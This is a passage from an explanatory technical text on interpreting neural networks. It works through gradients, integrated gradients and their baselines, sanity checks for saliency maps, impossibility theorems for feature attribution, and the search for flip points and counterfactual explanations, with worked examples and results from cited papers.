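The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the output space. For each matching pair of columns, Σ holds a number called the singular value. A small step along a column of V moves the outputs along the matching column of U by the length of the step times the singular value. A step of a given length has the largest effect along the column of V with the largest singular value.

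Suppose a network has two inputs and two scores, and its Jacobian has rows (3, 3) and (−1, 1). A small step in either input alone moves the scores by √10, or about 3.2, times the step. The decomposition gives singular values of 4.2 and 1.4. The larger value corresponds to raising both inputs equally, which changes only the first score. The smaller value corresponds to raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount, which changes only the second score. Testing the inputs one at a time would show that the scores are equally sensitive to both, but it would miss this pattern.

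For a single output, the decomposition gives only the gradient's direction and length. It measures steps by straight-line length, so rescaling an input variable changes the directions it finds, as rescaling x2 did in the first section. Like the gradient, it holds for small steps around one input.

### Where the slope is flat

At (0.8, 0.5), the example network outputs 1.05. Both ReLUs are on and their slopes with respect to x1 cancel, so the gradient is (0, 0.1). Ranking the inputs by slope would put x2 first, although x1 supplies 1 of the 1.05. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for this flattening of the output around the input. Some tools multiply each slope by its input's value, but that doesn't help here because x1 still scores 0.8 × 0 = 0.

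Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy called integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The investigator chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that input has moved:

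IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 crosses the ramp from 0.5 to 0.6 while α goes from 0.625 to 0.75. The slope in x1 is 10 on that eighth of the path and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 1.25, and multiplying by 0.8 gives x1 a credit of 1. The slope in x2 is 0.1 throughout, which gives x2 a credit of 0.05. The credits add up to 1.05, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

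Completeness also lets the investigator check the arithmetic, because software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. With five equal steps, x1 takes the values 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.8, none of which is on the ramp. The credits then add up to 0.05 instead of 1.05, so the investigator can tell that five steps are too few. With 100 steps, the credit for x1 is within 4% of 1.

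The choice of baseline is harder to check, because the credits add up correctly for any baseline. For the same input, (0.8, 0.5), they are:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| (0.55, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (0.7, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0.7, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | −0.05 |

Each row correctly accounts for the difference between this output and the output at the baseline. The user has to decide which comparison matters, and zero may not be a neutral baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same answers for handwritten digits, but the first takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline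 was a black image in both encodings, the maps were the same.

The straight line is also a choice, and it affects how credit is divided among the inputs. For the function x1·x2, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input half the credit, but a path that moves x1 first and x2 second gives all of it to x2. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates a theorem that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, and adds that averages over several paths can do so too. Shapley values are such an average, since each order of restoring the features is a path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path instead of the straight line. It notes that every path keeps completeness but may not treat interchangeable inputs alike.

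*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that path methods need a gradient that exists everywhere and changes continuously, which ReLU networks generally lack. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then runs along the corner of the ReLU, where the slope is undefined. Software usually takes the slope to be 0 there, which gives x2 all the credit. If the network instead uses the equivalent formula x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), x1 gets all the credit. Few real inputs will lie exactly on such a corner, but an image with many identical pixels might.

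### Reading the weights without an input

The weights determine which slopes are possible, so they can be used alone to estimate an input's importance, but the estimate can be too high. One method multiplies the weights along each path from the input to the output and adds up the absolute values of the products. The sum is an upper limit on the slope. In the example, x1 reaches the output through the first ReLU with a product of 10·1 and through the second with a product of 10·(−1), so the limit is 20. The true maximum is 10, because the second path can only cancel the first.

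The gap tends to widen as networks get larger. If N active paths have products of similar size and random signs, the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to N, while the actual sum grows only as √N. For 10,000 paths, the limit would be about 100 times too high. Finding the exact maximum instead is a hard computational problem, which a later section covers.

The size of a single weight is even less informative. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, but a search for large weights would find different ones.

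The slope of a network's output with respect to each weight shows which weight to adjust for the quickest change, but it is a poor guide to how much each weight contributes. If the output g of one path through a network is the product of its weights, the slope of g with respect to weight w_j is the product of all the other weights, or g/w_j. With weights of 0.1, 5 and 10, the output is 5 and the slopes are 50, 1 and 0.5. The smallest weight has the largest slope, although setting any of the three to zero would remove the whole output. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives 5 in all three cases.

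### Tracing a mistake to particular filters

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used slopes of this kind to find the parts of an image classifier responsible for its mistakes. For a misclassified image, they computed the slope of the loss, the measure of error used in training, with respect to every weight. They averaged the absolute slopes within each filter to get its score. Then they subtracted the filter's average score over a validation set and divided by its standard deviation, so a filter stands out only if the loss is unusually sensitive to it on this image. Dividing by each filter's standard deviation also removes the effect of multiplying and dividing weights by 10.

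To test the scores, they took every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 had misclassified and switched off filters in the network. Removing the 100 highest-scoring filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing about 30 of the highest-scoring filters corrected the classification of 12% of the images, the best rate they found. Removing more than that did more harm than good, presumably because the loss is also sensitive to filters the network needs.

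A second test changed the filters instead of removing them. Levin and colleagues took one training step on one misclassified image, updating only the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total. This corrected as many images as updating the whole network. It also corrected other images with similar filter scores, from a separate test set, more often than updating random filters did.

They then looked for the pixels that raised the scores of the worst filters. In a photograph of a great white shark that the network labelled a killer whale, these pixels covered a seal and a boat. Masking them changed the network's confidence as follows:

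| Masked area | Great white shark | Killer whale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07% | 78.36% |
| Seal | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Seal, boat and weaker areas nearby | 58.73% | 12.88% |

Pasting the highlighted region into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. This is better evidence than the masking, which might have worked by disturbing the picture in some other way. Levin and colleagues also masked highlighted background regions in many misclassified images. This raised confidence in the correct class on average, while masking the same number of random pixels had no significant effect. Random patches would have been a stricter comparison than random pixels, because scattered pixels rarely hide a whole object. The method needs the correct label to compute the loss, so it can only diagnose mistakes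 that are already known.

### Small input changes that alter the explanation

In the example network, the inputs (0.59, 0) and (0.61, 0) both get "yes", with scores of 0.9 and 1. The gradient is (10, 0.1) at the first input and (0, 0.1) at the second, so ranking the two coordinates by slope gives opposite orders even though the answer is the same.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that the same thing happens in image classifiers and that an attacker can cause it. They took 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet classified correctly. For each image, they searched for an imperceptible perturbation that changed the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards in proportion to each unit's difference from a baseline.

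Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 brightness levels left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000, for all three methods. Deliberate perturbations of the same size disrupted these rankings far more. In one image, the attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

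Their explanation is that the change in the gradient is roughly Hδ, where δ is the perturbation and H, the Hessian, is the table of slopes of the slopes. For a model with a single unit, S = g(w·x), every slope changes by the fraction

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With many inputs, this sum can be large even when ε is tiny. In this simplest model, all the slopes grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same. Reordering them requires several units that switch at different points.

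Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied the local Lipschitz constant to explanations, measuring how much an explanation can change for a given change in the input. Through a search, they found two nearly identical photographs of a dog whose gradient maps looked very different, even though a ResNet gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for "bull mastiff". Methods that only query the model, such as LIME, were generally even less stable.

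Ghorbani and colleagues write that the gradient map is still correct at both inputs, because it shows the network's sensitivity at each, and that sensitivity changes abruptly between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic responses, but someone using the model to learn about what it represents needs to know which features matter consistently.

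Another response is to use a series of gradients instead of one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) computes the gradient, blurs the pixels with small slopes, moves the rest along the gradient, and repeats. For a photograph of two dogs, the classifier gave a probability of 99.98% to "English springer" and 0.01% to "Border collie". The ordinary gradient highlighted both dogs for both breeds, while the repeated procedure highlighted the front dog for "springer" and the rear one for "collie". The paper shows only eight images, and the procedure doesn't converge, so the method keeps the best point it reaches.

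### Does the map depend on the network at all?

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network has learned. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

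Plain gradients changed substantially when layers were randomized, as they should, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the relevant area. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data.

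After the top layers were randomized, the positive and negative signs in the integrated gradients maps no longer matched the originals, and the signed rank correlation fell to about zero. The absolute values still showed the outline of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the method's multiplication by the input. For a digit on a black background, this multiplication gives the background zero credit whatever the gradients are, so the digit's shape shows through even if the gradients are pure noise.

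Several papers have responded to these findings. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the product of gradient and input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the labels are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomizing the weights does change the maps from every method it tested that leaves the backpropagated gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients on an Inception model, it found that randomizing only the last layer brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero, much like Adebayo and colleagues' result for signed maps. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to compare the maps' signed values or only their magnitudes.

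Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier built to show which image patches it uses, and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. However, even an uninformative method can pass. A method that displayed the weights in a random order would pass because its output changes whenever the weights do.

### Scores that shift without changing the answer

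The gradient of a raw score can change completely while the classifier's behaviour stays the same. Most classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of each score still changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Suppose the example network had a score f for "yes" and 1 − f for "no", and someone added 50·x2 to both. At (0.8, 0.5), the gradient of the "yes" score would change from (0, 0.1) to (0, 50.1), but every probability would stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how someone could alter a model to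 exploit this weakness in methods like Grad-CAM.

A simple defence is to take the gradient of a probability or of the difference between two scores, because a function g added to every score cancels in both. However, the gradient of a probability is close to zero when the classifier is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value.

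Ordinary training does not favour adding an arbitrary g, and the maps from ordinary networks do tend to show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the raw scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. They tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They added training to make the implied model of the images more accurate in one version and less accurate in another. They then used each version's gradients to pick the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy remained.

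The gradients did better when the implied model of the images was more accurate. Surprisingly, gradients from the improved network picked out the standard network's irrelevant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. That suggests a clear map may depend as much on the images as on the classifier's decision rule. Improving the maps this way lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. A network trained to keep its gradients small reached 76.60% and also gave better maps. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid gradients of raw scores where they can, and otherwise to use networks trained in one of these two ways.

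### Impossibility theorems

Completeness made integrated gradients attractive, but it also limits what the credits can reveal. Three one-input models can all output 0 at the baseline x1 = 0 and 1 at x1 = 0.8, yet respond differently to small changes around 0.8. The first is flat there, like the example network. The second, ReLU(5·x1 − 3), has a slope of 5 there. The third climbs to 2 at x1 = 0.6 and is falling through 1 at x1 = 0.8. Completeness gives x1 a credit of 1 in all three, so we can't tell from the credit whether raising x1 would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

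Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this holds for any method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. A user looks at a feature's credit and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's rates of correct guesses for the two behaviours, each taken over the least favourable model. The theorem states that

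specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the user can't be sure of doing better than chance. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, if it exists, always correctly answers questions about a small enough neighbourhood of the input.

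The theorem covers every model a network could represent, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test examples with each network. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. Then they tested whether they could use the credits to predict if the output was higher above or below the feature's current value, and if the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, could do better on simple tables. On images, every method did about as well as chance. The image result is less worrying because the features were single pixels, and people usually look at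 regions of a map.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question, then answering it by querying the model directly. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can submit the application with several higher incomes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead credits groups of features. It argues that crediting single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that crediting whole groups can succeed.

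*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the argument to retraining. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as height in the morning and height in the evening. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then reverse the order of the features from one network to the other, while a stable ranking must keep it the same. Calling the features tied avoids the conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete. The paper includes a version of its proofs in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The conflict is serious for a scientist who wants to learn which feature matters in the world. It matters less to an auditor of one deployed network, who needs a ranking faithful to that network and can accept a different one after retraining.

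## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

An applicant whom a bank has turned down usually wants to know the smallest change that would get the application approved, rather than the slopes and credits that describe the network's score. An investigator can find this change by searching for the flip point nearest to the application.

### The task as an optimisation

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, state the task for a classifier whose two outputs add up to 1:

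minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = ½

Here x is the real input, x̂ is the flip point and z₁ is the output for the first class. With more than two classes, the condition becomes z_i(x̂) = z_j(x̂), and z_i(x̂) must exceed the output for every remaining class. A network that recognises ten digits therefore has nine nearest flip points for each image, one for each digit other than the one it predicts.

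The search is for the nearest tie because there may be no nearest input with the other answer, as *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) points out. In the example network, with x2 held at 0, an input at x1 = 0.3 gets "no" and needs x1 above 0.55 to get "yes". No "yes" input is the nearest, because another always lies closer to 0.55, as 0.5501 does compared with 0.551. The nearest tie is at exactly 0.55. Several ties can be equally near, but the smallest distance is unique.

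Most tasks need further constraints. Pixel values must stay between black and white. If a table records occupation as a row of yes-or-no fields, exactly one must be yes. The investigator can also hold a feature fixed, such as race in the law students' records, and see how much farther away the nearest flip point is.

### Where the slope misleads

For a linear score, no search is necessary. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the distance to the boundary as

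distance = |w·x + α| / ‖w‖

where w is the list of slopes and the boundary is the set of points with w·x + α = 0. The shortest path to the boundary runs along w. At (0.58, 0), the example network's score is 0.3 above the threshold and its gradient has a length of about 10, so the formula gives the correct distance, 0.03.

At the flat point (0.8, 0.5), the score of 1.05 has to fall by 0.55 to flip the decision. The only nonzero slope there is 0.1, in x2, so extrapolating from it puts the flip at x2 = −5, a move of 5.5. But x2 can't go below 0. The nearest flip point is actually at about (0.545, 0.497), which is 0.255 away, and almost all of that change is in x1, the input whose slope is zero at the starting point.

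*Neural Expansion* (2026) includes an equation that shows where the prediction goes wrong. For a single score with threshold t, it reduces to

ε = (t − f(x) − R) / s

where ε is the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction, s is the slope in that direction at the input, and R is the part of the score's change that the slope fails to predict. In the direction of the true flip point, s is −0.001, so ignoring R would put the boundary 550 away. In fact, R is −0.5497, which is nearly all of the 0.55 by which the score falls. An investigator can't calculate R from the slope at the input, so the search has to compute new slopes as it moves.

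### How the search proceeds

A simple gradient-guided search works as follows:

1. Compute the score and the gradient at a trial point, which is usually the input itself at first.
2. Treat the network as linear there, and find the point nearest to the original input, within the constraints, where this linear version reaches the threshold.
3. Move towards that point, taking a shorter step if the real score doesn't change as predicted.
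4. Repeat until the score is at the threshold and no small move along the boundary brings the trial point closer to the input.

This search fails from (0.8, 0.5) because the linear version can't reach the threshold within the constraints. The best available move lowers x2 to 0, where the score is 1 and the slope in x1 is still zero. A search from (0.58, 0.5) starts on the ramp, and its first step reaches the nearest flip point.

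*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that trained networks also have flat areas far from the boundary, where gradients are close to zero. This made a common attack that follows the signs of the gradients much less effective at points away from the training data. An investigator can get around a flat area by starting from a real input that gets the other answer, or from a boundary point found by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs that get different answers.

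Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend an interior-point method, a standard technique for optimisation with constraints. If it fails, they recommend what they call a homotopy method. They first alter the network so that the input is itself a flip point. To do this, they make the network's units respond more gradually, which keeps the slopes from becoming too small or too large, and change the constants in the last layer until the two classes tie. Then they restore the original network in stages, starting each search from the previous stage's flip point. They got the best results with one to ten stages.

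The same idea works on the example network. Suppose we stretch the ramp to 11 times its width, subtract 0.277 from the score so that (0.8, 0.5) is on the boundary, and then undo both changes in three equal stages:

| Stage | Range of x1 covered by the ramp | x1 at the nearest flip point |
|---|---|---|
| Altered network | 0 to 1.1 | 0.8 |
| First | 0.17 to 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0.57 |
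| Third (original network) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.545 |

Each search starts on the current ramp, so it has a slope to follow. With only two stages, the last search would start at x1 = 0.604, just beyond the top of the original ramp, and would fail.

A search may reach the boundary but miss the nearest flip point. Suppose the example network also answered "no" whenever x1 was above 0.95. The nearest flip point to (0.8, 0.5) would then be 0.15 away, at x1 = 0.95. A search that started on the lower ramp would still stop at 0.545, because the other boundary points nearby are farther from the input. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the closest result makes this error less likely.

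A flip point found this way gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Deutch and Frost show in *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists* that finding the true minimum is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Proving that no closer flip point exists requires different, slower methods, which are covered in the section on the cost of the search.

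### What flip points showed on small networks

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested their method in 2019 on networks with 12 hidden layers. Computing a flip point took less than a second on a 2017 MacBook for handwritten digits, small photographs and breast-cancer records. It took about five seconds for census records, which mix continuous and categorical fields.

One network classified a handwritten "8" as a "3" with 98% confidence. The image was 0.16 from the boundary with "8", while the next nearest boundaries, with "5" and "2", were 0.56 and 0.58 away. For every misclassified digit close to a boundary, the boundary with the correct digit was the nearest or tied for nearest. Confidence was a poor guide to errors, since the networks assigned at least 80% confidence to more than 73% of their mistakes.

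In the breast-cancer data, the mean distance to the boundary was 0.022 for test cases the network got wrong and 0.103 for those it got right. The network's confidence was at least 97.4% on every mistake. Distance therefore seems to be a better warning of error than confidence, but the evidence is limited because the mean for errors comes from only about six cases (the network was 94.7% accurate on about 114 test cases).

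Distance from a decision boundary also helped identify which digit images mattered most in training. A network trained on the 9,463 images closest to a boundary reached 97.9% accuracy on the test set. Networks trained on the same number of random images averaged 96.2%, and one trained on the images farthest from a boundary reached 90.6%.

The census network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person it placed above that level, the nearest flip point differed from the person's record in six fields. The last column shows how much each difference adds to the distance under Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's scaling.

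| Field | Record | Flip point | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0 | 625 | 0.31 |
| Capital loss | 1,902 | 1,862 | 0.40 |
| Hours per week | 60 | 59.8 | 0.17 |
| Race | White | Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.41 |
| Employer | Private | State government | 1.41 |
| Marital status | Married to a civilian | Married to a member of the armed forces | 1.41 |

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that the influence of race on this prediction should be questioned. It should, but their scaling may have exaggerated that influence. They scaled continuous fields from 0 to 100 and coded categories as 0 or 1, so changing a person's race counts as much as changing their working week by 1.7 hours. They acknowledge that their scaling is not the best possible and that a different one could change the result. Searching again with race held fixed would show how much the prediction depends on race.

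These results have other limits. The distances for digits are measured in wavelet features, a compressed description of the image, so 0.16 is not a distance in pixels. The networks were small and used a smooth activation function, which suits a gradient search better than ReLU does. Because the search can stop early, an input that seems far from the boundary may be close to it.

### Larger networks and many nearby flips

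A follow-up, *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), adds constraints on which features may change. It notes that the computation needed to find a flip point is proportional to the computation needed to run the model, so anyone who can run a model can also audit it this way.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) applied an interior-point method to the pixels of small colour photographs, using two ResNets. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then the next shortest at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tested random mixtures of these directions.

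The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and the boundary usually stayed close in the mixtures too. In the ordinary network, the perturbations were still hard to see after 50 directions. These results are evidence against the idea that images which fool a classifier are isolated points.

A single flip point is harder to interpret when dozens of perpendicular changes flip the answer at nearly the same distance, because small differences in training could plausibly make a different one the shortest. For images, it is safer to collect many flip points and look for what they share. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do this with principal components, which the section on grouping explains.

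How a network was trained affected the distance from the test images to the decision boundary more than its design or accuracy did. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set, moved the boundary farther from the test images and made it flatter.

### Why the nearest change to a photograph looks like noise

An unconstrained search on a photograph usually returns a faint speckle spread over the whole image. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses two possible causes.

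The number of inputs is one factor that affects what the smallest change looks like. Suppose a linear score gives each of an image's 150,528 numbers a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 1, its full range, moves the score by 0.01. Changing every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score moves it by 1.5, even though the L2 length of this change is only 0.39, compared with 1 for the first. A search for the shortest change will therefore spread it over the whole image.

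The other cause is the number of layers. If each of 20 layers multiplies a change in some direction by 1.5, the change is about 3,300 times as large by the output. The smallest change that alters the decision will tend to use such directions, whether or not they relate to the object in the picture.

Elliott and colleagues also note that when the image and its flip point are in the same linear region, the smallest change in L2 distance is a rescaled gradient. This makes it no easier to read than an ordinary gradient map. Researchers disagree about whether the speckle in these maps reflects real features of the data.

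### Restricting where the image may change

Deutch and Frost limit how much of the image can change. Their method takes a gradient step, replaces the result with the nearest image that satisfies the constraints, and repeats. It isn't guaranteed to converge, but it worked in their experiments.

One experiment used a photograph that Inception-v3 had labelled "meerkat" with 82% confidence, and searched for changes that would bring this below 15%. With no constraint, the search altered every pixel, and the areas that changed most had little to do with the animal. When only 1% of the pixels could change, most of the changes fell on the meerkat's head and torso. Limiting the changes to at most ten superpixels gave an even clearer result. The constraint guarantees that the changes will be concentrated somewhere, so the evidence about the classifier is their location.

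Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, ask which small part of an image is enough to keep the score high. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi gave each mask a single total for its score, its size and its smoothness. The result depended on how heavily each was weighted, and there was no clear way to choose the weights. The 2019 method fixes the area instead:

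m_a = the smooth mask covering a fraction a of the image that gives the highest score

The mask keeps the selected area sharp and blurs the rest. To keep that area at a set size, the software sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. It also limits how quickly the mask can change from one pixel to the next, which prevents speckle. After trying several sizes, the investigator keeps the smallest mask for which the masked image scores at least as high as the original. Fong and colleagues call this an extremal perturbation.

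Showing the classifier only about 15% of a porcupine photograph produced a higher score than showing it the whole image. Blurring only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Together, these results are good evidence that the classifier relied on a compact area.

In principle, an extremal mask also shows that no smaller mask would be enough, but Fong and colleagues tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and a gradient search may miss the best mask of a given size. Each mask took 1,600 steps, or 9,600 for all six, so the method needs more computation than RISE, which uses 8,000 queries.

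### Keeping the changed image plausible

Elliott and colleagues let every pixel change, but limit the effect on the network's intermediate layers. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′·Σ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ·‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. T is a negative target, so the first term pushes the image across the boundary. C_l is the output of layer l. The middle term, called a perceptual loss, penalises changes in these outputs, which discourages directions that grow rapidly from layer to layer. The resulting changes are still invisible to the eye, but a map of their size tends to highlight the object and not the background.

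Elliott and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and comparing it with the labelled object. The box missed the object in 43% of cases with the perceptual loss and 46% without it. Multiplying the map by the gradient reduced the miss rate to 41%, compared with 44% for integrated gradients and 48% for Grad-CAM. Differences this small should be treated with caution, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise by trying many combinations on 1,000 images.

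To produce an explanation that people can see, the search needs a model of what real images look like. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The search changes the image to make the classifier give a chosen answer, but before each query it adds some noise to the image and uses the diffusion model to remove it. This also removes fine speckle, so the search has to find larger, more natural changes, such as a different mouth.

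The diffusion model may also alter details unrelated to the decision, such as the hairstyle when the decision is whether a person is smiling. A second step therefore marks the areas that changed most, restores the original image everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested the method on faces, changing whether a classifier detected a smile or labeled the person as young, and on traffic scenes, changing the classifier's output from "forward" to "slow down". The method produced the chosen answer at least 95% of the time. In the smile task on small images, a face-recognition network matched 99.9% of the altered faces to the original person. The changes affected an average of 2.8 to 2.9 facial attributes, depending on the distance measure, compared with 3.7 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method.

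Each of these constraints hides some of the network's behaviour. If a classifier reacts strongly to a texture that the diffusion model removes, the constrained search will never find it, so testing for attacks or faulty cameras still requires the unconstrained search.

### Describing a region of changes

A flip point makes poor advice because it lies exactly on the boundary, and the region with the desired decision may be very narrow beyond it. *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that a 10% lower debt-to-income ratio would have been enough. If she comes back with a ratio 11% lower, she will expect a "yes", but the flip point doesn't guarantee one. The paper's method instead finds a symbolic correction, which is a region of changes that all produce the desired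 decision.

The method builds this region out of the linear regions of a ReLU network:

1. Use a gradient search to find one small change that gives the desired answer.
2. Record which units are on at that point. The inputs with the same units on form a region with flat sides, and requiring the desired class to score higher adds one more side. Every input in the resulting region gets the desired answer.
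3. Switch one unit at a time to find the neighbouring regions, and keep those that share a boundary where the desired answer still holds. Repeat from each new region, up to a maximum number of regions.
4. Fit a simple shape, such as a triangle or a box, inside the combined regions and enlarge it as far as possible.

In the example network, the input (0.51, 0) gets "no". The gradient search raises x1 to just above 0.55, which is on the ramp and gets "yes". The first region is the part of the ramp that gets "yes", and switching on the second ReLU adds the flat area from x1 = 0.6 to 1. The resulting explanation is that any x1 above 0.55 and up to 1 gives "yes".

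Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 rejected inputs for each of three networks:

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs with a correction | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications | 1,000 | 85 | 20 minutes |
| Difficulty of logic problems | 800 | 81 | 2 minutes |
| Drawings of a cat | 4,096 | 75 | 13 minutes |

The overall average was about 12 minutes per input, compared with one second for a flip point on a small network. Solving the equations took less than 2% of the 12 minutes. Most of the rest went on passing them to the solver through slow software, so a better implementation could be much faster. To keep the explanations readable, only five features could change for mortgages and logic problems, and no more than two at a time. In one mortgage case, raising the limit from 100 regions to 2,000 made the correction almost nine times as large, but increased the time from two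 minutes to nearly 28.

Every change inside the shape is certain to produce the desired answer, but a smaller correction may exist elsewhere. A correction may also exist when the method finds none. In the example network, the gradient search in the first step would only raise x2 from (0.3, 0) and never reach the ramp.

The method suits decisions where one answer is better for the user than the other. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the work, considered such decisions the method's main use. The guarantee covers only the network's answer. Only about 6% of the applicants that the mortgage network predicted would default actually defaulted, so someone who follows the method's advice may change the network's answer without becoming a safer borrower.

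A region found by varying only two chosen features can also leave out a change that would be easier for the person to make. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different changes, chosen partly by which features the person can alter. For example, a loan applicant who can't reduce her debts might still be able to borrow less.

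## Probing language models by changing words

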